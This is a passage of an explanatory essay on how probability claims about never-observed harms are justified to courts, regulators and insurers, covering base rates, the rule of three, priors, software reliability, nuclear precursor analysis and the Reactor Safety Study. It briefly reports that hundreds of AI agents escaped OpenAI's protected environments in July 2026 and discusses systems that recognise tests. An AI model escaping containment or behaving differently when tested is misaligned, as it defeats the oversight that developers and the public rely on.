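# Justifying probability claims about unprecedented harms to courts, regulators and insurers

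## Probability without a track record, and what each institution asks of it

An unprecedented harm is one of a kind or size that nobody has yet observed. Its past frequency is zero or undefined, so the usual method of estimating a probability, counting past cases, gives no usable answer. Courts, regulators and insurers must still decide whether to halt, permit or cover activities that might cause such a harm. People who present probabilities to these institutions base them on statistics from long records without a failure, models of how smaller faults combine into an accident, climate simulations, animal tests, pandemic models or expert judgment.

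An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from past claims. People in the United States reported a home structure fire every 96 seconds on average in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries*. That is about 329,000 fires over the year. PropertyCasualty360 (2022), using figures from the Insurance Information Institute, reported that about one in 385 insured homes had a fire or lightning claim and that the average claim was just over $77,000. Spread over 385 homes, that claim costs about $200 per home, which the insurer uses as the starting point for its premium.

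In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The plaintiffs' filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with events that had already happened, including the escape of hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI's protected environments that July. But the plaintiffs also fear products that "could kill us all", and the judge has no past cases from which to work out a rate for that outcome.

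In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can assemble such a group.

### Base rates and the reference class problem

A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. One in 385 is a base rate, and the comparable cases are insured American homes. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which cases are comparable. The set an analyst chooses is called the reference class, and a different choice can give a very different rate.

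In an invented example, an insurer is pricing cover for a 1920s timber house with a new sprinkler system. One in 100 old timber houses burns each year, but only one in 2,000 houses with sprinklers does. The house belongs to both classes, and both are sensible. At $77,000 a claim, the expected loss is $770 a year at the first rate and $38.50 at the second. The insurer could count only old timber houses with sprinklers, but it may have records of just forty, none of which has burned, and that is too few to give a reliable rate.

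Actuaries face the problem daily and manage it by subdividing their classes, then adjusting the rate for special circumstances. But the subdividing has no natural stopping point. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* describes a paradox: if the houses in a class were alike in every respect, either all of them would burn or none would, leaving no probability to estimate. A useful class therefore always gives up some similarity among its members to include more of them.

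The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every leading account of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency, faces the reference class problem, because the probability of a single event depends on which facts about that event one takes as given. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this argument to people who try to avoid the problem by calling their probability a personal belief. They still have to explain which objective considerations should constrain that belief, which raises the same problem.

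For an unprecedented harm, no reference class offers a workable compromise between similarity and sample size. Any class narrow enough to be clearly relevant contains no events, and widening it until it contains some brings in cases that an opponent can fairly call irrelevant. Someone estimating the chance that a new technology will cause a mass disaster could count every major technology since the steam engine, or only those that closely resemble the new one, of which there may be none. Critics who argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe should not guide policy rely partly on this difficulty.

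### Frequencies, models and degrees of belief

Two witnesses can both say "one percent" and mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* surveys the main meanings philosophers have proposed, and Psillos and Stergiou's *Probability and Induction* (2024) distinguishes a person's belief, the frequencies in observed data, and a system's real tendency to produce an outcome. In practice, the useful question is where the number came from.

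Some probabilities are frequencies, calculated by counting past cases. A frequency is only as reliable as the assumption that the next case will resemble the past ones, and an unprecedented harm has no past cases to count.

A model-based probability comes from a description of how something works. The simplest model is a perfect die, which has six equal faces and therefore a one in six chance of landing on each. Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw such a die several hundred thousand times to find this out, and just as ridiculous to calculate from first principles how many buildings will burn. Analysts of rare disasters nevertheless attempt something close to the latter calculation, using observed failure rates for the parts. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the model gives a probability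 of one in a million. If whatever disables one safeguard always disables the other, the probability is one in 1,000. Nobody has observed the disaster in either case, and the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about how the failures are related.

A degree of belief, or credence, is how confident a person is that something will happen. It can draw on any evidence, including evidence that doesn't fit into a table or model. As a result, two well-informed people can give very different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

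Most estimates of unprecedented harms mix all three. An analyst puts counted failure rates into a model and fills the gaps with judgment, and the figure that reaches a judge or an underwriter doesn't show which parts came from which source. Knight called a probability with no valid basis for classifying cases an "estimate", and his typical example was a business decision such as whether to extend a factory. But he also thought that cases range by degrees from a nearly uniform group of fire risks to an almost unique judgment, and that there is probably always some basis for comparison. So there may be some evidence about the probability of a harm even if it has never happened.

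Without a track record, the probability is usually itself in doubt. This doubt is called ambiguity, and Knight illustrated it with an urn. One person knows only that the urn holds red and black balls. Another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If they have to bet on red, the first person has to treat the chance as 50 percent, while the second can rely on 75 percent. A few draws from the urn would change the first person's 50 percent estimate, whereas a few tosses of a fair coin would not change the 50 percent chance of heads.

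Knight held that for a single case taken by itself, a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty call for the same conduct, which is to act on the best estimate available. Measurement is useful when cases can be grouped. He borrowed the example of champagne makers, who lose a steady proportion of their bottles to bursting and treat the loss as a fixed cost. Fire insurance likewise lets building owners treat the risk of fire as a fixed cost. A judge who must rule on one possible catastrophe has no other cases to average it with, and neither does a society that would not survive a wrong answer. Knight made a similar exception himself, as he thought that no intelligent person would treat a single case as wholly isolated unless a whole fortune or a life was at stake.

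### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 200 unrelated events a 10 percent chance, about 20 should occur. Chance alone could explain 15 or 26, but not 60. If 60 occurred, anyone using the forecasts would know to adjust them upward.

Testing probability estimates against outcomes requires many forecasts. Suppose an expert gives a certain disaster a 2 percent chance of happening by 2030, and it does not happen. That outcome is consistent with 2 percent, but also with one in a million or 30 percent. If the disaster had happened, that would not have refuted the expert either, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen. A single outcome can contradict only a forecast of zero or 100 percent. Formulas exist for scoring even a single forecast against its outcome, but one score is not enough to distinguish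 skill from luck.

An institution can still examine the forecaster. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* describes this as another way of forming a class, by collecting one person's decisions in all sorts of situations rather than other people's decisions in similar situations. Formal methods for scoring experts on questions with known answers rest on the same idea. Knight added that people judge someone's powers of prediction within a more or less defined field, and this qualification still applies. The reference class problem therefore arises for forecasts too. A good record on elections or next year's hospital admissions is evidence about a forecast of human extinction only to the extent that both draw on the same skill, and no one can check that directly.

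*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) gives some hope when there are many predictions, because analysts can then check them against outcomes across many overlapping groups at once. It offers no statistical solution for the individual case.

Calibration is even harder to check when the probabilities are very small. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a one in 1,000 chance, most likely none will occur. But there would also be a 37 percent chance of none occurring if the true probability of each were one in 100, ten times the forecast. Confirming that someone is well calibrated at the levels that matter for catastrophes can take thousands of resolved forecasts, and hardly anyone has made that many.

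### What a court, a regulator and an insurer each need

A court deals with evidence in two steps. It first decides whether the evidence is admissible, which for expert testimony depends largely on whether the expert used a reliable method. The judge or jury then decides whether the evidence meets the standard of proof, which in most civil cases is "more likely than not", or above 50 percent.

The 50 percent threshold applies to whatever the law requires a party to prove, which is not always that the harm will happen. A plaintiff who must prove that a disaster will happen loses with a 2 percent estimate, however sound the estimate is. The same estimate might be enough if the plaintiff must prove only that the defendant is creating a serious risk. The evidence would have to make it more likely than not that the figure is about right, and the law would have to regard a 2 percent chance of that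 disaster as serious. The law must also first allow the plaintiff to sue over an injury that has not occurred. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers answered "not so fast" when asked whether such suits could be brought over AI.

A regulator first needs legal authority. A statute defines what the agency may control and what it must find before it acts, often in terms such as "unreasonable risk" that give no number. The agency also needs a record that will survive review, because companies that lose from a rule commonly challenge it in court. In the United States, the reviewing judges ask whether the agency stayed within its powers and gave a rational explanation based on the material it had. They do not ask whether the harm was more likely than not, so an agency can act on a small probability if the statute permits it and officials can show where the number came from and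 how they answered objections. An eminent expert's unexplained estimate is weak support in such a record, even if it is accurate.

An insurer needs a price and a limit on its total loss. The price can be wrong even with excellent data. In 2023, US homeowners insurers paid out $1.11 in claims and expenses for every dollar they collected, according to the Senate committee testimony *Examining Insurance Markets and the Role of Mitigation Policies* (Gordon, 2025). An insurer can survive a bad year like that and raise its premiums. The limit on total loss matters more when the harm is unprecedented, as the fire figures show.

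Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 homes, each with a one in 385 chance per year of a $77,000 fire. It should expect about 260 claims a year, or $20 million. If the fires are independent, the number of claims will stay between roughly 230 and 290 in nineteen years out of twenty. If each home has the same chance of fire but a single event would burn all of them together, the expected loss is still $20 million a year. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but in the year of the event it owes $7.7 billion, which is 385 years of premiums if premiums equal the expected loss. No ordinary company could hold this second portfolio without a cap on what it pays. Many harms that have never happened are of this second type, since a flaw in one widely used product can injure all its users at once.

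### The two errors

Each institution can err by acting against a harm that would not have occurred, which is a false alarm, or by failing to act against one that does occur, which is a miss. In a simple model of the choice, let *p* be the probability of the harm, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F* and not acting has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the usual civil standard of proof. If the loss from a miss is 99 times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 1 percent.

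The model assumes that action would prevent the harm and that someone can put a value on both losses. It also adds up losses that fall on different people. When a court wrongly halts an activity, the defendant loses its investment and its customers go without the product. When the court wrongly refuses to halt it, the injury falls on the plaintiffs and on people who were never party to the case. Compensation can make up for some of these losses, but not for deaths, and a company that has caused a large enough disaster will not have the money to pay it.

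A regulator's mistakes affect more people. A needless ban or delay costs firms sales and deprives the public of the product's benefits, which for a medicine may include lives saved. The people who would have benefited seldom know who they are, while the victims of a danger the agency overlooked usually do, as do journalists and legislators. Officials therefore have reason to fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm, though industry pressure and the prospect of losing in court push them the other way.

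An insurer that overestimates a danger charges too much or refuses cover. It loses business to competitors, and its would-be customers either carry the risk themselves or give up the activity. If it underestimates the danger, its shareholders pay first. Once their capital is gone, policyholders with unpaid claims and any public fund that backs them bear the remaining losses. Because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, the insurer has the least reason to prepare for the largest losses.

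Experience only partly corrects these errors. If no catastrophe follows a ban on something that might have caused one, nobody can tell whether the ban prevented it or it would never have happened anyway. A missed danger does come to light, but only after it has caused harm. By contrast, an insurer can use hundreds of house fires every year to make small corrections to its estimates.

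## What a record without failures can show

A record with no failures can rule out high failure rates, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. The rates it can rule out depend mainly on the number of trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on the new one covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted.

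### The rule of three

If *p* is the chance that a patient reacts, and patients' reactions are independent, the chance that none of *n* patients reacts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a record with no reactions is, and statisticians conventionally reject any *p* that would give such a record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest *p* they would not reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so this limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

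This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For the 167 patients, the upper bound is 1.8 percent, 12 times the old agent's rate of 0.15 percent. Bringing the bound down to that rate would take 2,000 patients without a reaction.

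The bound does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 1.8 percent. That claim also requires a prior, which is a view of which rates were plausible before the data came in.

### Laplace, Jeffreys and the choice of prior

Laplace's rule treats every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely before any trials. After *r* failures in *n* trials, it gives the next trial a (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of failing. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent, which changes the formula to (*r* + ½)/(*n* + 1). Statisticians use either when they want to assume as little as possible.

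Winkler and colleagues also tried a prior based on what radiologists already knew. It had an average of 0.15 percent, the old agent's rate, and a 95 percent chance that the new agent's rate was less than five times that. The same 167 patients then give these results:

| Prior | Chance that the next patient reacts | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (all rates equally likely) | 0.59% | 1.8% |
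| Jeffreys | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Based on the old agent | 0.022% | 0.11% |

The first column varies by a factor of 27, although nobody disputes the data. If dozens of patients had reacted, the three priors would have given similar answers. With no reactions, the answer depends largely on the prior, and Laplace's is strange here because it gives even odds that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a prior based on real information and report the full range of uncertainty. In a hearing, the analyst would have to defend the prior with evidence, since an opponent can change the answer by choosing another.

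Using the upper bound to be cautious can also understate a risk. The newborn daughter of one of the paper's authors tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. If her parents had used the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2 percent. The paper's own best estimate of the false-positive rate put that chance at 5.3 percent.

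### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators of civil aircraft ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

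By the rule of three, supporting the figure through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies day and night would still take about 340 years, and a single failure in that time would leave the figure unsupported.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the available shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One was to track how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs and then project the trend forward. In one of the six programs they analyzed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They calculated that even if such trends continued indefinitely, testers would have to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the last bug they needed to find before the chance of failure on a ten-hour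 flight fell to one in a billion.

Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if the versions share some weaknesses and actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

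Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000. That person would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

### Evidence about the design

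A stronger prior would help only if it were very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a user wants to conclude that a program has a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failure, after seeing it run for only 1,000. The user would have needed to put that chance at 46 percent before the test began, so the test added only four percentage points.

Engineers can justify some prior confidence by keeping a design simple, changing a trusted design only slightly or proving mathematically that the program meets its specification. Such a proof does not show that the specification fits the real world. The developer's past successes also justify some confidence, but a short record of them adds little. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, Laplace's rule still gives the next one a one in 12 chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes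 that the new project is comparable to the old ones, which is the reference class problem again.

Regulators responded in two ways. Aviation authorities kept the demanding target for aircraft but set no numerical requirement for software errors, relying on good engineering practice instead. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. The British rule is easier to defend because assessors claim only as much reliability as evidence can support. Targets still became stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, reported that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, 100 times stricter than the requirement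 for an earlier plant.

### Counting precursors

A precursor is a lesser event that completes part of the path to a disaster, such as the failure of a reactor's main pump on a day when the backup works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analyzed such events since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts began by screening about 19,400 reports that plants had filed between 1969 and 1979, and found 169 precursors. They placed each one on an event tree, a diagram of the ways an incident can develop, and calculated the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

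In simplified form, the estimated accident rate is the sum of the precursors' chances of becoming accidents, divided by the years of operation. Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years contain no accidents but 20 precursors, each of which had a one in 100 chance of ending in severe damage to the reactor core. The estimate is 0.2 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. Without the precursors, the record would support only an upper limit of about one per 330 reactor-years, by the rule of three.

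*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the program's first report, estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or one in about 430 reactor-years. An NRC summary gave a range of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000. One of the three major contributors it listed was the Three Mile Island accident, which damaged the core, so this record was not quite free of failures. The report's comparatively high estimate was controversial. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to one in about 6,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and added protective features, but warns against reading long-term trends into the program's reports because the selection rules and models kept changing.

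The method needs nearly complete reporting. American plants must report such events by law, inspectors work at every site, and the penalties for failing to report are severe. The method also needs a model of the steps between the precursor and the disaster. Analysts can use the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 in this way only if they can describe the steps that would have followed and estimate their probabilities.

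### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many measurements. Under fairly general conditions, this maximum follows one of a few known patterns, much as the average of many independent measurements tends toward a bell curve. Engineers use these patterns to estimate the probability of floods higher than any on record.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models, the AI systems that generate text in reply to users' queries. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the public may send it billions a day. If 10,000 test queries produce no dangerous answer, then under the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, a billion queries a day would produce 300,000 dangerous answers.

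The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, got more information out of each test query. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe reply on the first attempt might get a dangerous one on the thousandth. They called the chance of a dangerous reply the query's elicitation probability and looked at how the highest values grew as they added queries. Their method applies a transformation that should make the extreme end of the distribution straight, fits a line to the ten highest values, and extends that line.

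In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 has one in 1,000 (10⁻³). The tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 3 percent (10⁻¹·⁵), and the worst of 100,000 about 18 percent. The developer would have a warning before any test had produced a dangerous answer.

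To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from up to 90,000. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all settings, forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

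These results support extrapolation over two or three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked forecasts over that range. The tests also drew the small and large query sets from the same source, but real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt to the model.

Research published in 2026 has concentrated on measuring very small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates and targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into stages. If one answer in 100 reaches the first stage, one in 100 of those reaches the second and one in 100 of those reaches the third, the overall probability is one in a million, and a few thousand samples may be enough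 to estimate it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from inside the model to identify partial answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event, then draws more samples from those. Both methods reduce the sampling needed, but neither can show that the test queries resemble real ones.

### Problems with the trials

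All these calculations depend on what counts as a trial. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests, made up of 100 trivial variations on each of 30 scenarios, and the variations of a scenario always succeed or fail together. The developer has effectively run 30 trials, so the upper bound is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Whether a record contains failures also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts failures in use by multiplying a model's failure probability by the expected number of queries. It does this under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish and any failure to refuse.

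Test conditions may also differ from those in use. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert results between environments. By 2011 cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the main doubt was now whether the simulation, and the program that judges its results, could be trusted.

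A software repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so the failure-free hours before the repair are no longer direct evidence about the program now running. Littlewood and Strigini write that in some large systems, programmers eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

The most serious problem arises when a system can recognize a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. A million clean tests of such a system include no trials under the conditions of actual use, so running more would not help. Observing the system in use would help, but for a catastrophic failure the warning may come too late.

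### Disasters that leave no observers

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that past frequencies understate the danger of disasters that could leave nobody to record them. In its example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Of 200 such planets, on average 100 would have no eruption, and people would survive on ten of the other 100. Ten of the 110 planets that still have people, or 9 percent, would then have an eruption in their past, so the true probability is 5.5 times the frequency in the survivors' records. If nobody could survive an eruption, every planet that still had people would have no eruption in its record, however high the true rate.

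Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is itself evidence. With the figures above, a planet's people have a 55 percent chance of surviving one period but only about a one in 400 chance of surviving ten. People who have survived ten periods therefore have good reason to think that eruptions are rarer than in this example. Thomas argues that over a long record this effect cancels the bias, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide. The 2010 example leaves the effect out because it fixes the true probability at 50 percent.

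Scholars disagree about whether people can treat their own existence as evidence that fatal disasters are rare. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that they cannot do so in any simple way, since observers will always find that their planet has lasted long enough to produce them. Thomas argues that a Martian watching Earth from safety would take its long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare, and sees no good reason for an Earthling with the same information to disagree. Thomas's argument seems stronger, at least for hazards with a long geological record.

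For some hazards, analysts can avoid the question by using evidence that does not depend on anyone having survived. Ćirković and colleagues note that astronomers now estimate the danger from asteroids mainly by searching for asteroids, not by counting craters on Earth. For a new technology, the record covers only a few years or decades, so surviving it so far is weak evidence of safety on either view.

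## Calculating a disaster from its parts, and the chance that the calculation is wrong

A nuclear plant can run for decades without a meltdown, but its pumps, valves and switches fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Probabilistic risk assessment uses those counts to calculate the probability of an accident that nobody has seen. Analysts identify which failures would together cause the accident, estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the estimates.

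### Fault trees and event trees

NRC analysts placed precursors on event trees, which begin with a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree begins with the failure of one safety system and works backward to the faults that could cause it. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used event trees to define thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail.

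Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power once every ten years and then needs at least one of two backup pumps to cool the reactor core. In every 1,000 times a pump is needed, its motor fails four times, its valve sticks three times, and a mechanic has left it disconnected three times. Any of these faults stops the pump, so the analyst adds their probabilities and gets about one in 100. Cooling fails only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies that probability by itself and gets one in 10,000. The event tree then combines the loss of power, the loss of cooling and the failure of the containment (the sealed building around the reactor), which happens in one meltdown out of ten.

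The multiplication assumes that the pumps fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several safeguards. *WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC (Bartel 2016), gives the example of two pumps that fail because workers maintained both incorrectly. If the same maintenance mistake disables both pumps in one of every 1,000 demands, and each pump still fails once in 100 demands overall, the chance that both fail is 0.001 for the shared mistake plus 0.009 × 0.009 for separate faults, or about one in 925.

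| Event | Independent pumps | With the shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail when needed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Core melts, per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,250 |
| Core melts and containment fails, per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 92,500 |

The shared mistake accounts for only a tenth of each pump's failures, yet it makes a meltdown about 11 times as likely. Adding a third pump would make a loss of cooling 100 times less likely if the pumps were independent, but only about 7 percent less likely if the same mechanic services all three and repeats the mistake.

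A natural event can also be the common cause of several failures. After an earthquake in 2011, Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had emergency power to cool its reactors. The tsunami that followed disabled the power supply and other vital systems, and three reactor cores melted.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American officials had wanted a probability for a reactor disaster since the 1950s. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the worst accident it could foresee. The consequences were alarming, and the AEC had no method for calculating how unlikely they were. Some of the experts it consulted refused to give a number, because giving one would suggest that the probability could be known.

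An update in 1965 found even worse consequences. According to Bartel, a contractor then put the probability of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) and one in 10 million billion (10⁻¹⁶) per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. AEC officials recognized that this was absurd and blamed the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause. They did not publish the update, and when Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, they refused but promised a new study.

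Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. Some 60 people spent three years and about $4 million on it. NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) explains that fault trees were good at revealing unexpected weaknesses, but that the meltdown odds calculated from them were realistic only if engineers had enough data and could imagine the important sequences of malfunctions. Rasmussen warned an AEC official at the outset that the results might be quite inaccurate.

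The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American plants of the relevant types had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above about one in 67 per reactor per year. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower, and that difference came from its model.

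The executive summary estimated that, with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people had a one in a million chance each year, about the same as a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American population center. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident and left later cancers to a separate table. The summary gave the accident probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five in either direction. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the analysts had considered every accident sequence, but said they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

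### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study had created a misleading impression of certainty. In response, the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the margin of error was too narrow, but could not say by how much.

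The reviewers found that the analysts had treated common causes inadequately, which probably made the estimate too low, and had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which made it too high. In 1975, for example, when a seven-hour fire damaged more than 1,600 cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, operators shut the reactor down safely by making emergency repairs. The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human error added as little to the risk as the analysts claimed. They also noted that no tree can be mathematically complete, so analysts have to show with reasonable assurance that whatever they left out is small.

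Reviewers also complained that they could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end and that the study's staff had evaded some sound objections to the draft. They said the executive summary, the part that most politicians and members of the public read, described the contents poorly. The electric power industry's research institute disputed part of this verdict in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, arguing that the study's figures were at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four and were probably quite pessimistic.

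In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall estimate as reliable. The commission still supported wider use of the method. It told its staff that they could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, with due regard to the criticisms, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. This distinction is sensible because an error that affects two designs equally may cancel out when an analyst compares them, but it remains in full when the analyst gives the probability for one design alone.

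Ten weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A cooling pump failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. A relief valve then opened as intended but failed to close, and coolant escaped through it. Ambiguous instruments led the operators to believe the valve had closed, and they shut off pumps that the core needed.

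Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks of this kind were more dangerous than engineers had thought. Most earlier safety work had focused on large pipe breaks. The team had also predicted that the containment would hold in such an accident, and it largely did. But they had analyzed a different make of reactor, and none of their accident sequences included operators turning off the pumps after misreading an instrument. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the accident as restoring the study's credibility.

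The accident supported the study's account of how a meltdown could happen, but not its estimate of how often one would. American plants had probably run for about 400 reactor-years by then. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2 percent. At five times that rate, the top of the study's margin of error, it was about 10 percent. One accident was too little evidence to establish the rate, but it favored the higher one. The NRC's first count of precursors, in 1982, gave a rate 46 times higher than that of Rasmussen's team, although the estimate for the following two years was much lower.

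Probabilistic risk assessment became routine as data accumulated. In 1990 the NRC published a study of five plants that drew on 15 more years of research and operation. The results were similar to those of the 1975 study, though the plants appeared somewhat safer. A 1995 policy statement called for using the method in all regulatory matters as far as the data and techniques allowed, and guides in 1998 and 2004 explained how plant owners could use it to justify changes and how good the assessments had to be. The NRC also kept its older rules, which require plants to withstand a list of specified accidents however unlikely each one is, so it does not rely on the calculated probability alone.

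### The chance that the argument is flawed

Analysts can widen a margin of error to cover uncertain failure rates, but not easily to cover a mistake they don't know they have made. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat this as a problem of conditional probability. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report can give only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters to a decision-maker is

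P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

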